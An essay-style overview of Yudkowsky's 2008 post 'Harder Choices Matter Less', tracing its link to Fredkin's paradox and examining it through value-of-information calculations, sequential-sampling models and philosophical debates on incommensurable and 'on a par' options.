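# "Harder Choices Matter Less": Yudkowsky's argument about closely balanced options

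## What the 2008 post says

*Harder Choices Matter Less* (2008) is a short blog post about decision-making by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality. He argues, half in jest, that if someone cannot choose between two options, the options are probably about equally good, so it matters little which one the person takes. The idea has been known since the 1980s as Fredkin's paradox, and several later guides to decision-making give much the same advice.

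### The argument

Yudkowsky's example is a restaurant menu. A diner who prefers Pepsi to Coke orders Pepsi and thinks no more about it. The same diner may then spend several minutes on the hamburger and the hot dog. Those minutes are a sign that the diner has no strong preference between the two and would be about as content with either, so the slowest choice of the evening is probably also the one that makes the least difference. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

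1. If you cannot decide between two options, they seem about equally appealing to you.
2. If two options are about equal, you lose little by taking the wrong one.
3. So if you cannot decide, you may as well flip a coin.

Yudkowsky adds that if the pros and cons are not balanced, the decision should be simple. This restates step 1 rather than adding a second reason, because "hard choices are balanced" and "unbalanced choices are easy" are logically equivalent. A single unbalanced choice that was still hard would count against both. The argument does not depend on every balanced choice being hard. For example, one reader commented that they could barely tell the two colas apart, and such a person can easily pick either.

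There is a small jump between the first two steps. Step 1 concerns how the options *seem* to the person choosing, and step 2 concerns how good they *are*. Yudkowsky covers the jump with a distinction: the stuck diner is either close to indifferent between the two meals or, given what the diner knows at present, close to indifferent between their expected utilities. Expected utility, or expected value, is the average of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely it is, as judged on present information. For outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

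EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose the diner rates meals from 0 to 10. The hot dog is a reliable 7. The hamburger is a 9 when one cook is on duty and a 5 when the other is, and the diner thinks each is equally likely. The hamburger's expected value is then also 7 (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5). The gap, meaning the difference in expected value between the two options, is zero, even though one meal will turn out two points better than the other. As long as the diner knows nothing more, choosing by coin flip loses no expected value. Asking the waiter who is cooking could still lead to a better choice, so Yudkowsky does not treat ignorance in the same way as indifference.

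A choice is close if the gap between the options is small, however large the outcomes are. A choice is hard if the person finds it difficult to settle, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky infers that a hard choice is close, and that a close choice matters little. His opening line, "...or they should, logically speaking", completes the title. The "should" is needed because people plainly do treat hard choices as if they mattered a great deal.

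### The limits Yudkowsky sets

Most of the post consists of qualifications. Yudkowsky calls the coin flip a tongue-in-cheek suggestion, better suited to a menu than to choosing a college major. He thinks a student torn between two majors is more likely to be ignorant of what each would lead to than to have no real preference between the results. He suggests that the student first gather information through a couple of part-time jobs that show where graduates in each field work, and agonize only afterwards.

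Other people already have the information but cannot combine it into a decision. Yudkowsky tells them to list the pros and cons on paper, or to write down the conflicting considerations and decide which is generally the most important. He says this is clearly better than a snap decision either way. Flipping a coin would be a mistake here, because the evidence the person already has may well favour one side.

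Yudkowsky's advice reverses when longer thought is likely to make the answer worse. Extra time gives people more opportunity to rationalize and to think up rare or extreme considerations, whose emotional pull can then decide the matter. His example is a buyer who accepts a longer commute every working day to get a house with an extra room for Grandma, who visits once a year. He advises people who expect to outsmart themselves this way to make a snap decision in the direction they already lean, which is probably where they would have ended up anyway. This differs from flipping a coin because even a slight lean reflects something the person knows or wants.

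In all these cases Yudkowsky calls the recommended step "obvious". The student who is stuck on "which major?" can easily answer "what should I do next?" A reader stated the same idea explicitly in the comments, citing their Universal Theory of Decisions, worked out some years earlier: "A decision is either easy or it doesn't matter". Its corollary was that if a decision is not easy and does seem to matter, you are thinking about the wrong decision. Someone stuck between two universities should be asking whether they know enough to choose. If not, they can find out more without agonizing.

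This lets the slogan still apply to large dilemmas, but it weakens the slogan's claim. The student has learned only that going over the same two options again is a poor way to choose a major, not that the choice matters little. Yudkowsky also offers little help in telling ignorance from indifference. A person who mistakes the first for the second will flip the coin too early, and Yudkowsky's only guidance is that ignorance is the more likely explanation when the dilemma is large.

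Yudkowsky does allow for agonizing over important decisions, provided the process is "currently going somewhere, not stuck". A commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site that now carries the post, later suggested checking this by estimating the value of each option, thinking more, and estimating again, perhaps a week later. The suggestion came in a thread about which of several research organisations to give money to. One participant had said that this looked like a case of harder choices mattering less. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that the choice was hard for lack of information, not because the options were known to be close. In replying, the commenter also described the post as half joking and heavily qualified.

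Suppose the estimates for two causes are 38 and 41 in March, and 42 and 40 in April. The ranking has flipped, but the figures have hardly changed, so the decision is probably not very important. If they instead go from 38 and 41 to 1,500 and 90, and a month later to 150 and 190, the research is still changing the estimates substantially and it is reasonable to continue it. The commenter allowed an exception for very large sums. The difference between $5,000,010,000 and $5,000,000,000 is proportionally tiny, but it matters a lot if $10,000 can save lives.

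### Fredkin's paradox

Marvin Minsky had published the post's central idea more than twenty years earlier in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book that explains the mind as the joint work of many simple parts. He credited the idea to his associate Edward Fredkin, an American physicist and computer scientist, and named it Fredkin's paradox. A choice can get harder as the two options become closer in appeal, even though, to the same degree, "the choice can only matter less". People who spend longer on harder choices may therefore spend the most time on those that matter least.

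Minsky used the paradox to explain taste. People often cannot say why they like a certain style of furniture or dress, and he suggested that style is a set of rules they fall back on when their ordinary reasons cancel out. Making each arbitrary choice the way one made it last time saves mental work, and the harder the decision, the more it saves. Minsky therefore relies on habit where Yudkowsky would flip a coin. Habit has some advantages, since a room furnished in one familiar style is easier to take in and less distracting than a room full of unrelated objects. Minsky thought people should turn to rules of style only when they are fairly sure that further thought will waste time, which is close to Yudkowsky's condition that agonizing should be making progress.

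A natural response to the paradox is to match the time spent on a decision to its importance, but this requires judging how much thought the choice deserves, then how much thought to give that judgment, and so on without end. In practice people have to stop somewhere and use a rough rule, such as the coin or the habit.

*Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox and is Ethics a Waste of Time* (2018), a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, applies the paradox to medical ethics, using the example of whether to give life-sustaining treatment to an extremely unwell child. If such cases are hard because the outcomes, though different, are about equally good or bad, then ethicists who spend hours on them may be wasting their time. Few people would accept deciding the child's treatment by coin toss, and the post defends careful deliberation on other grounds.

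Yudkowsky mentions neither Fredkin nor Minsky in the 2008 post, and no source shows that he took the idea from them. The similarity is weak evidence that he did, because people can easily reach the idea independently. The reader with the Universal Theory of Decisions had reached it alone, and another commenter recalled seeing behavioural economists make the claim.

### Publication and later use

*Harder Choices Matter Less* first appeared on 29 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog then written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. It is a minor piece compared with his others from that summer. LessWrong lists it as a one-minute read, and an archive listing there shows 57 points from readers' votes and 24 comments. "The True Prisoner's Dilemma", which Yudkowsky published five days later, has 246 points and 117 comments in the same listing.

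On 18 August 2012 a LessWrong user called MinibearRex opened a new discussion of the post, *SEQ RERUN: Harder Choices Matter Less*. It was part of "Rerunning the Sequences", a series in which volunteers went through Yudkowsky's old posts in order so that people could read and discuss them again. The thread included a one-line summary from the LessWrong wiki, which suggests, as a question, that a hard choice means the alternatives are about equally balanced. The summary covers only step 1 of the argument and omits the advice about majors, lists and snap decisions.

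Whether the post belongs to "the Sequences" depends on how broadly the name is used. MIRI's *Rationality* (2015), a release notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, applies it to the several hundred essays he wrote for the two blogs between 2006 and 2009, which include this post. The institute's book of the same year, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, collects 333 of those essays, including 58 that had not originally been part of any named sequence, according to Rob Bensinger's announcement of *Rationality* (2015). "Harder Choices Matter Less" is not in the book's contents list, although several longer posts from the same month are.

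Most recorded uses of the post involve small, everyday choices. In the 2012 rerun thread, one reader said the post had come to mind during the board game Catan, which begins with each player choosing where to place a settlement. The reader found it tempting to agonize over the first placement but not worth wasting the other players' time. Another reader had trouble applying the argument to the choices they most associated with agony, such as whether to break up with someone or whether to jump from a burning building.

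Similar advice appears on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. In a thread on uncertainty and anxiety about decisions, one commenter listed ideas that help them stop worrying, including the thought that hard decisions are usually the least important. Choosing between eating and slamming one's head against a wall is easy because the options are so different, while ordering from a menu is harder because everything on it should be good. Another participant pointed out that a decision can also be hard because one knows too little about the outcomes, and can then matter a lot. This probably applies to choosing a career but not to choosing a pen. Lynette Bye's *How to Make Easy Decisions* (2022) recommends flipping a coin if the pros and cons of two options roughly cancel out, unless one can get information that would show which is better.

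Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, gives the boldest version of the argument in her workbook *How to Decide* (2020): "When a decision is hard, that means it's easy". She asks readers to imagine choosing between a week's holiday in Paris and one in Rome, which many people would find difficult, and then to replace Rome with a trout cannery. The choice becomes easy, and Duke concludes that the closeness of the options had been slowing the person down. If Paris would raise your happiness over the year by 4.9 per cent and Rome by 5.1 per cent, all the extra research goes into a difference of 0.2 percentage points. To break a deadlock, she proposes the Only-Option Test, in which you ask whether you would be happy with each option if it were the only one available. If both pass, you can flip a coin.

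Duke would spend the time earlier, sorting good options from bad, and choose quickly once two or more good ones remain. She applies this to colleges, houses and job offers as well as holidays, because nobody can find out in advance which of two similar houses they will enjoy more over ten years. Yudkowsky did not go that far. He thought a student stuck between two majors probably lacks information that a part-time job could supply, whereas Duke thinks someone who has narrowed the field to two good colleges has probably learned most of what there is to learn. The two can agree about how to choose from a menu and still give the same student opposite advice, depending on how much they think the student could still find out.

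## What is at stake in a close choice

The second premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that a close choice matters little. Whether this is true depends on what "matter" means. It can mean the gap, which is how much a person expects to lose by taking the option that currently looks slightly worse. It can also mean how differently things could turn out under the two options, or the value of information, which is how much better the person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. A close choice has a small gap by definition, but the difference in outcomes and the value of information can both be very large.

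### Two coins

In an NPR column carried by WLRN, Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a choice between two bets, one paying $5 if a quarter lands heads and the other paying $5 if a dime does. Each bet has an expected value of $2.50, so the gap between them is zero, but their outcomes can still differ. Half the time the coins land the same way, and the choice makes no difference. The other half, only one bet pays, so the choice decides whether the person gets $5 or nothing.

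Lombrozo thinks a choice between moving to Los Angeles and moving to New York, or between two medical treatments, can have the same structure. The two cities may have the same expected utility when the person decides, yet one may turn out to suit them much better. People foresee this, which is why Fredkin's paradox is little comfort to someone losing sleep over a decision. She concludes that a good way of deciding should also minimize future regret.

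This explains well why close choices feel important, but it is a weaker reason to spend longer on them. Thinking about the quarter and the dime does not improve the odds, and a person who picks the losing coin has made no mistake. David MacIver's *How to Make Easy Decisions* (2021), an essay that shares its title with Bye's, gives a similar example in which someone must predict whether a die will show a six. "Not six" is plainly the right answer, but people who give it tend to feel foolish if a six comes up. MacIver thinks much of the effort people put into such choices is a performance that protects them from blame. He takes regret more seriously when the person could have foreseen the bad result with more effort.

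In Lombrozo's case, only a look at the coins would help. Someone who saw both before betting would win whenever at least one showed heads, which happens three times in four. This would raise the expected value from $2.50 to $3.75, so the look is worth $1.25 even though the gap between the options is zero.

### What it is worth to find out

The same calculation works for any two options. Let D be the true value of option A minus the true value of option B. The person does not know D but thinks it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The size of m is the gap, and s measures how far D could easily lie from m. Suppose m is positive, so the person would choose A today.

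Learning D changes the choice only if D turns out to be negative. The person then switches to B and gains −D. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, counting zero whenever A was right all along. Writing D as m + sz, where z is a standard normal variable, D is negative when z is below −m/s, so the average is

∫ (−m − sz) φ(z) dz, taken from −∞ to −m/s.

The first term integrates to −m·Φ(−m/s) and the second to s·φ(m/s). Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a given point. The formula also covers a person who leans towards B if |m| replaces m:

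Value of perfect information = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) traces this result to a 1959 book by Robert Schlaifer. The table applies the result to choosing a meal and choosing a degree. The true difference between the options has a standard deviation of £1 for the meal and £100,000 over a lifetime for the degree.

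| Gap | Value of perfect information | Meal (s = £1) | Degree (s = £100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40s | 40p | about £40,000 |
| 0.5s | 0.20s | 20p | about £20,000 |
| s | 0.08s | 8p | about £8,000 |
| 2s | 0.008s | under 1p | about £850 |

The top row describes two exact ties. Someone who picks at random will be wrong half the time and will lose 0.8s on average when wrong, so the expected loss is 0.4s. Although the gap is zero in both cases, this loss would justify months of research for the degree but hardly a conversation with the waiter for the meal.

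The figures confirm an objection that a reader raised under Yudkowsky's post in 2008. The reader expected a given opportunity to learn to be worth most when two options have equal expected value, and thought any sound version of the slogan had to be consistent with this. In *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, Delquié (2008) proves under quite general conditions that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less as their preference for one strengthens.

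A medical example shows the same pattern without a bell curve. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, analyses the choice between monitoring a patient who may develop a disease and treating the patient aggressively at once. Suppose that staying healthy under monitoring is worth 1, falling ill is worth 0, and an unpleasant treatment that always prevents the disease is worth 0.8. The two options tie when the patient's risk is 20 per cent, and knowing for certain whether the disease would develop is then worth 0.16. That knowledge is worth only 0.08 at a risk of 60 per cent, where treatment is clearly better, and 0.016 at a risk of 2 per cent, where monitoring is clearly better.

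Information has no value if it cannot change the choice. A commenter on Vaniver's LessWrong post *Value of Information: Four Examples* (2011) described a hospital rule, "don't test if it won't change the treatment". Doctors there had not tested an elderly woman with classic cancer symptoms, because she needed treatment for something else first whatever the result. The thread also has a rule of thumb for people who cannot specify a whole distribution. If the possible differences lie symmetrically around the estimate, learning which option is better is worth at most half a standard deviation. It can be worth less. If the true difference is certain to lie between 10 and 20, for example, the better option is already known and the information is worth nothing.

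Yudkowsky recommends gathering more information when a dilemma is large, which answers most of the objection in practice. With up to £40,000 at stake, finding out more is clearly better than flipping a coin now. The slogan therefore holds for the choice of which degree to name today, but not for the whole decision while the student can still learn more.

The £40,000 is also an upper limit, because a part-time job reveals only part of what a career would be like. Bickel shows that, at an exact tie, evidence with a correlation of ρ to the true value is worth ρ times as much as perfect information. If the evidence from the job had a correlation of 0.3, it would be worth about £12,000 to the student.

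Imperfect evidence loses its value faster than perfect information as a person comes to favor one option. In Bickel's example, an oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. For $2 million, it can buy a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. If the company cares only about average profit, perfect information would be worth $3.96 million, but Bickel's formula values the survey at about $0.8 million, which is far less than half of that and below the survey's price. If the company had expected the well only to break even, the same survey would have been worth about $4 million.

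### Why thinking runs out

Information is most valuable when the options are tied, but that is also when it is hardest to get enough of it. Suppose each piece of evidence shows the true difference, D, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n pieces has an error of σ/√n. To be fairly sure which option is better, a person needs this error to be no more than about half of D, so n must be at least 4σ²/D². If σ is 10 points and the true difference is 2 points, this takes 100 observations. If the true difference is 1 point, it takes 400. Halving the difference quadruples the number of observations needed and halves the gain from choosing the better option, so each point gained takes eight times as many observations.

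The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (2018), written for clinical trial designers, gives the same rule for a standard trial with two equal groups. *Open Problem* (2016), a paper on finding the best of several options by sampling, cites a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that even the best method, for a given reliability, needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 1/gap². The gap here is the true difference in average payoff, not the difference a person expects on present information. For two options, Farrell had shown in 1964 that a person who does not know the gap in advance needs slightly more samples, by a factor that grows as ln ln(1/gap). That expression is about 2 for a gap of one thousandth and below 3 for a gap of one millionth.

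People seldom need to be sure which of two nearly equal options is better, because choosing the worse one makes little difference. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a calculation by Manski and Tetenov for a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments. They found the expected loss by multiplying the probability of adopting the worse treatment by the difference in success rates. This loss is small when the treatments are almost equally good, and also when they are very different, because the worse treatment then seldom does better in the trial. It is greatest in between. If doctors adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial, the expected loss peaks at about one percentage point, when the treatments differ by three points and doctors choose wrongly about 35 per cent of the time. If they rely on a conventional significance test, it peaks at about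 five points.

This supports the slogan for options that really are nearly equal. It also suggests that someone who has to decide should usually take the option that looks better so far, without waiting for proof. But a person who is stuck does not know whether the true difference is tiny or moderate, and that affects how much more thought the choice deserves.

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) show that being stuck is evidence about how far apart two options are in value. They model someone who receives a steady stream of noisy evidence about the options and loses a fixed amount of value for every moment of delay. The running total of the evidence tends to drift towards the better option, and drifts faster the further apart the options are. The person should choose once the evidence favours one option strongly enough, and they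 calculate how strong it has to be at each moment.

Whether someone should accept weaker evidence as a close choice drags on depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose they know that one option is better by a fixed amount but not which one, as when someone has to say whether a blurred letter is a c or an e. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, they can only conclude that it was mostly noise. They know no more about which option is better than when they began, so they should keep gathering evidence and require it to be as strong as before.

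With meals, houses and jobs, people usually do not know how far apart the options are. Evidence that stays balanced for a long time then suggests that the options are nearly equal, which is a reason to stop deliberating. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that in this case, the lead one option needs before a person should stop shrinks towards zero as time passes. This is because new evidence changes a well-informed opinion less than a poorly informed one, and because a person who is still undecided after a long time probably has little to lose by choosing either option.

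Under the value-of-information formula, the stakes can fall quickly. Suppose each week of research tells the student as much as they knew at the outset. After n weeks, the standard deviation is £100,000/√(1 + n). If the degrees still look equal after three weeks, the standard deviation is £50,000 and perfect information is worth about £20,000. If they still look equal after 24 weeks, the standard deviation is £20,000 and perfect information is worth about £8,000. Eventually, another week of research costs more than its expected benefit.

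The result also makes Fredkin's paradox less paradoxical. Strzalecki (2023) says in the lecture slides *Sequential Evidence Accumulation* that people who knew they were indifferent would toss a coin at once, but they first have to find out that they are indifferent. Spending longer on close choices than on clear ones is therefore not a mistake in itself. Fudenberg and colleagues also expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the true difference in value is the same, because the values of houses vary more and people start out less certain about them.

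The model also implies that quick decisions are, on average, more likely to be correct than slow ones, because clear evidence tends to come early when the options are far apart. A person who decides quickly would still choose better if made to wait. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the finding to people who can choose which option to study at each moment. Both results assume that the person's initial beliefs are sound. Strzalecki notes that the pattern reverses for trick questions, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

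A more important condition for using this as advice is that the time spent must have brought in evidence. A student who has spent six months rereading the same two prospectuses has not learned that the degrees are equally good. The evidence is balanced because there is hardly any of it, and the standard deviation is still close to £100,000. The student should stop rereading the prospectuses but should not flip a coin yet. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that agonizing is worthwhile only while it is making progress.

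### Three kinds of tie

When there is little uncertainty, the diner knows both meals well and likes them equally. The gap between them is small, little can go wrong, and there is almost nothing to learn. MacIver describes a teacher who holds out a ball in each hand and asks new students to pick one. Most hesitate, although the choice makes no difference. "Harder choices matter less" is correct here in all three senses of "matter", and a coin flip is as good as any other method.

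When the person can reduce their uncertainty, the slogan is right only that choosing at random today would lose nothing compared with choosing either option today. It is wrong if the person takes it as a reason to stop looking. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of the board game Go, where some moves look either very good or very bad and the player has to work out which. MacIver had a client who was considering a major change to the way they worked, with large possible gains and losses. A long discussion showed that the client could try the new arrangement for a couple of months, which would reveal much of the benefit at little risk, though it would not settle everything.

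Sometimes the easiest way to learn about the options is to choose one. MacIver imagines two restaurants with good reputations, where people disagree strongly about which is better. The obvious way to find out is to eat at one, so the person may as well pick at random and use the experience next time. This works because a bad dinner does little harm and the choice will come up again. The same advice would be poor for deciding whether to have children, MacIver's main example of a hard decision, because having them is irreversible.

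**Sometimes the person cannot reduce the uncertainty.** In MacIver's example, someone wins £100 for correctly guessing heads or tails. The outcome matters, but effort does not improve the chance of winning. Some important decisions are partly like this. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that much of a student's experience at university depends on roommates and individual teachers, whom nobody can assess in advance. Trying to learn more can also be harmful. For example, someone may be hesitating between two possible partners who know each other, where getting closer to one would spoil their chances with the other. More deliberation is pointless in such cases, as the slogan implies, but the slogan is misleading if it suggests that little depends on the result. A person with insurance or savings to fall back on is better placed to choose at random.

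All of this assumes that the options have some definite gap, even if the person does not know it.

### Deciding how long to decide

To apply this advice, a person has to judge how uncertain they are and whether they can reduce that uncertainty, and that judgment takes effort too. Anyone who tries to match the time they spend on a decision to its importance faces the same endless regress. The psychologist Gary Klein raised this regress as an objection to optimizing in "The Fiction of Optimization" (2001).

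Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with the question of how much to save for retirement. Before choosing a sum, you could choose a method for choosing it, and before that, a way to choose the method. Each level takes much more thought than the one below it, and the benefit soon becomes small. The regress is therefore a serious problem for anyone who insists on the best possible amount of thought, but much less of one for anyone who accepts a reasonable amount.

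A rough rule or a time limit is enough to stop someone from deliberating too long. A diner might allow two minutes to choose a meal, and a student might allow one summer and two part-time jobs to choose a degree. These limits won't be exact, but a diner who stops a minute too late has lost only a minute. The student's limit deserves more care because more depends on it, but a few minutes' thought will show that a summer is more sensible than an afternoon.

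Rough rules sometimes produce poor choices. Thorstad describes a traveller who books the first hotel that costs less than $150, has three stars, offers breakfast and is within five miles of a conference. The traveller may pass over an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one that costs almost $150. Thorstad argues that the rule and the booking need separate assessments, so it can be rational to use the rule even though this booking was a mistake.

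People can also decide when to stop deliberating without calculating anything. Thorstad points to research on the feelings that accompany thinking, such as a sense of being right or of having made an error, and argues that people can use these to manage their deliberation. A feeling of going round in circles is one such signal, and it takes no effort to notice. It can show that the current line of thought has stopped helping, but not whether a phone call or a trial month would help, so it helps to ask that once before flipping a coin.

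## Choices that are hard for other reasons

The first premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that if a person cannot decide between two options, the options must be about equal. This seems natural if every option has a value and deciding means finding the highest one. Rational choice theory treats decisions this way, and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that it leaves no room for a choice that is difficult in principle. If the aim is to maximize some value, the only possible difficulty is a hard calculation. She discusses several kinds of choice that do not seem to fit this theory, including dilemmas and "big decisions".

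### The small-improvement test

Suppose you cannot choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. The example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it to introduce the problem. The law firm now raises its offer by £500 a year. The legal career has become slightly better, but you probably still cannot choose. Had the two careers been exactly equal, the extra £500 would have settled the matter, just as 10p off one of two identical cans of soup would. In steps, the argument is:

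1. Neither law nor music is better than the other.
2. Law with the extra £500 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £500 is still not better than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music. Steps 2 and 3 show that this is false, so they are not equally good.
5. Law is therefore neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good.

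The argument is much older than Yudkowsky's post. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The test rules out exact equality, but Yudkowsky claims only that the options are about equal. If music is better by the equivalent of £2,000 a year and you have not noticed, an extra £500 should change nothing. Larger raises are more informative. If an extra £3,000 would make you choose law, and a similar raise for the clarinettist would make you choose music, the two careers are fairly close. If you would still be undecided at an extra £20,000, it is hard to believe that the careers are close.

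### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that one career is better and you do not know which. For this to explain the result, you must be unsure of the careers' expected values, not just how they will turn out, perhaps because you cannot say how much a life of music is worth to you. If you were unsure only of the outcomes and the expected values were equal, a guaranteed £500 would put law ahead. When you are unsure of the expected values, it does not follow that the choice matters little, because the better career may be much better.

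The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, doubts that ignorance explains every hard choice. She imagines someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the person still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. It is odd to say this person is missing a fact, because people have some authority over what tastes better to them at the moment. They might misjudge slightly, so Chang suggests adding more cream until the improvement is too large to overlook.

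John Broome offers a second explanation in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He thinks "better" is vague, much as "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer to which career is better. Suppose law scores 9 for money and 5 for satisfaction, while music scores 4 and 8. Suppose also that money should get between 30 and 50 per cent of the weight, and nothing determines the exact figure. Music leads by 6.8 to 6.2 if money gets 30 per cent, but law leads by 7 to 6 if it gets 50 per cent. Raising law's money score to 9.1 still leaves music ahead at 30 per cent, so this small improvement doesn't make law definitely better.

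Whether such a choice matters little depends on how vague "better" is. If the acceptable weights ran only from 37 to 38 per cent, the careers would never be more than 0.04 points apart and the slogan would hold. If they ran from 10 to 90 per cent, the difference could exceed 4 points.

Raz himself thought that the two careers are incomparable. If so, the gap between them is undefined rather than zero. A person can use reason to rule out options that are worse than another available option, but has to choose among the rest by will. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, quotes Raz's warning that incomparability shows the limits of reason, "not the insignificance of our choice". The slogan therefore fails on this view too.

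Chang thinks the careers can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every possible result. She adds a fourth, "on a par", and explains it by describing differences in value by their size and direction. When one option is better, the difference has some size and favours that option. When two options are equal, the difference is zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero but still favours neither. This can happen when two options are very different in kind but broadly similar in overall value, as when two very different student essays may both deserve a B.

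Chang argues that such options are comparable. In a version of her argument that Boot discusses, career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. If A's salary score fell to 1, A would be clearly worse than B, so the two would be comparable. Chang then raises the score back to 10 in small steps. She thinks no single small step could make comparable careers incomparable, so the original A must also be comparable with B.

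Boot replies that the comparison does change as the salary rises. At a salary of 1, A is worse in both salary and environment, so there is no need to weigh one against the other. Once the salary passes 5, they have to be weighed, and whether this is possible is the point in dispute. Chang later restricted the argument to cases that involve such weighing from the start. Boot answers that calling one career clearly worse in those cases already assumes that the two values can be weighed.

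If Chang is right, the slogan is still partly true. When two options are on a par, neither is far worse than the other overall, though they may lead to very different lives. But this kind of difficulty doesn't indicate how much is at stake, since Chang finds it in choices of hairstyle and toaster oven as well as career and spouse.

### Picking, choosing and the coin

Flipping a coin may be a reasonable way to make a choice even if a lot depends on it. In "Picking and Choosing" (Social Research, 1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish picking from choosing. People choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent, as they might be between identical soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a sweet, because you would rather have one than none,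 but no reason to take any particular one.

The would-be lawyer is not indifferent in this strict sense. But some philosophers think a choice is justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than any other, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the economist Amartya Sen. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh 2007) also argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. On this view, Yudkowsky's advice still holds, but for a different reason: you may flip a coin because neither result would be a mistake, even if a great deal depends on the choice. This reason does not apply when one option is worse and you don't know which, but might have found out.

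Flipping a coin a second time can leave you with a worse version of an option you had at the start. Suppose you flip a coin between a career in music and a legal job at £60,000, and it lands on music. A year later the firm offers you the same job at £55,000. You still can't decide, so you flip again, and this time it lands on law. You now have the job you could have had a year ago, for £5,000 less. This could not happen if music and the first legal job were equally good, because the second offer would then be worse than music and you would turn it down.

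Broome thinks that if "better" is vague, one of the two decisions in such a case was definitely wrong, although there may be no fact about which. In the same volume, Chang denies that there was any mistake, because people must be free to change direction even if they lose something by it. Either way, flipping a coin is safer for someone who flips it once and keeps to the result. A career usually goes well only if the person stays with it for some time.

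Chang mainly objects that flipping a coin is the right response only when options are equally good. Her chapter describes a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. If the teacher arbitrarily declares one more beautiful, the question of how they compare remains open. When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can do better by committing to one than by arbitrarily picking. You might put yourself behind the financial security of a legal career, much as people put themselves behind a spouse's needs or a political cause. This gives you a new reason to choose law, and you may then have more reason to be a lawyer than a musician. Someone else with the same options could commit to music and be equally right.

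Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and you can withdraw it later. Chang doesn't think it is compulsory either. A person may instead "drift" into law because it is the easiest path or because it would please their parents, and she accepts that drifting is rational too. That concession weakens her case against flipping a coin, because if taking the easiest path is an acceptable way into law, it is hard to see why flipping a coin is not.

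Boot has the most serious objection to Chang's view. Nothing about the two careers gives you more reason to commit to security than to music. If something did, one career would be better and they would not be on a par. The commitment is therefore as arbitrary when you make it as the act of will that Raz described. Boot compares the move from incomparability to parity with explaining an untreatable disease differently, which does not make it curable. It is also unclear whether people can create reasons this way. Luke Elson, another contributor to Andersson and Herlitz's volume, points out that promising someone £10 creates a reason by changing the facts, whereas simply willing a reason into existence changes no facts. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, acknowledges that such a power seems mysterious.

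Once you have chosen music, being committed to it gives you a reason to refuse the £55,000 job, whereas having picked it by a coin flip alone would not. Broome accepts this but calls it only a partial solution, since a person with many commitments can still face choices that none of them settles. You can also combine the two methods by flipping a coin to select a career and then committing to it.

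Chang has also argued that people sensibly go on deliberating after they realize that neither option is better, which suggests that they are creating reasons as they do so. Elson's simpler explanation is that checking again can be worth the effort when the stakes are high. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after he had found one that looked best, partly for reassurance. But he would not spend time choosing between two bunches of bananas, one riper and one bigger, even though they might be as difficult to rank as two careers.

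### Children, jobs and Sophie's Choice

A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a choice between conflicting values can be very hard and still affect the rest of a person's life. The examples included whether to have children and whether to take a job in another city if it means losing a relationship.

In the small-improvement test, few people torn between a job and a partner would make up their minds because of an extra £500 a year. Raz suggests a reason unrelated to how close the options are. He imagines someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. People typically find such an offer insulting, and Raz thinks that refusing to trade companionship for money is part of what it means to have that kind of relationship. Someone who ignores the raise may therefore be showing what the relationship means to them, rather than that the job is about equally good.

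When a couple cannot decide whether to have children, the case for flipping a coin is that neither decision would be a mistake if neither life is better. But the decision is still a big one, and the couple cannot easily rule out that one life would suit them much better. A coin flip also leaves out that parents have to stand behind their decision for many years, which Chang's account explains. The reader recommended working out which value you care about more. That is close to Yudkowsky's advice to decide which consideration is generally the most important, so the example is a stronger objection to his slogan than to his advice.

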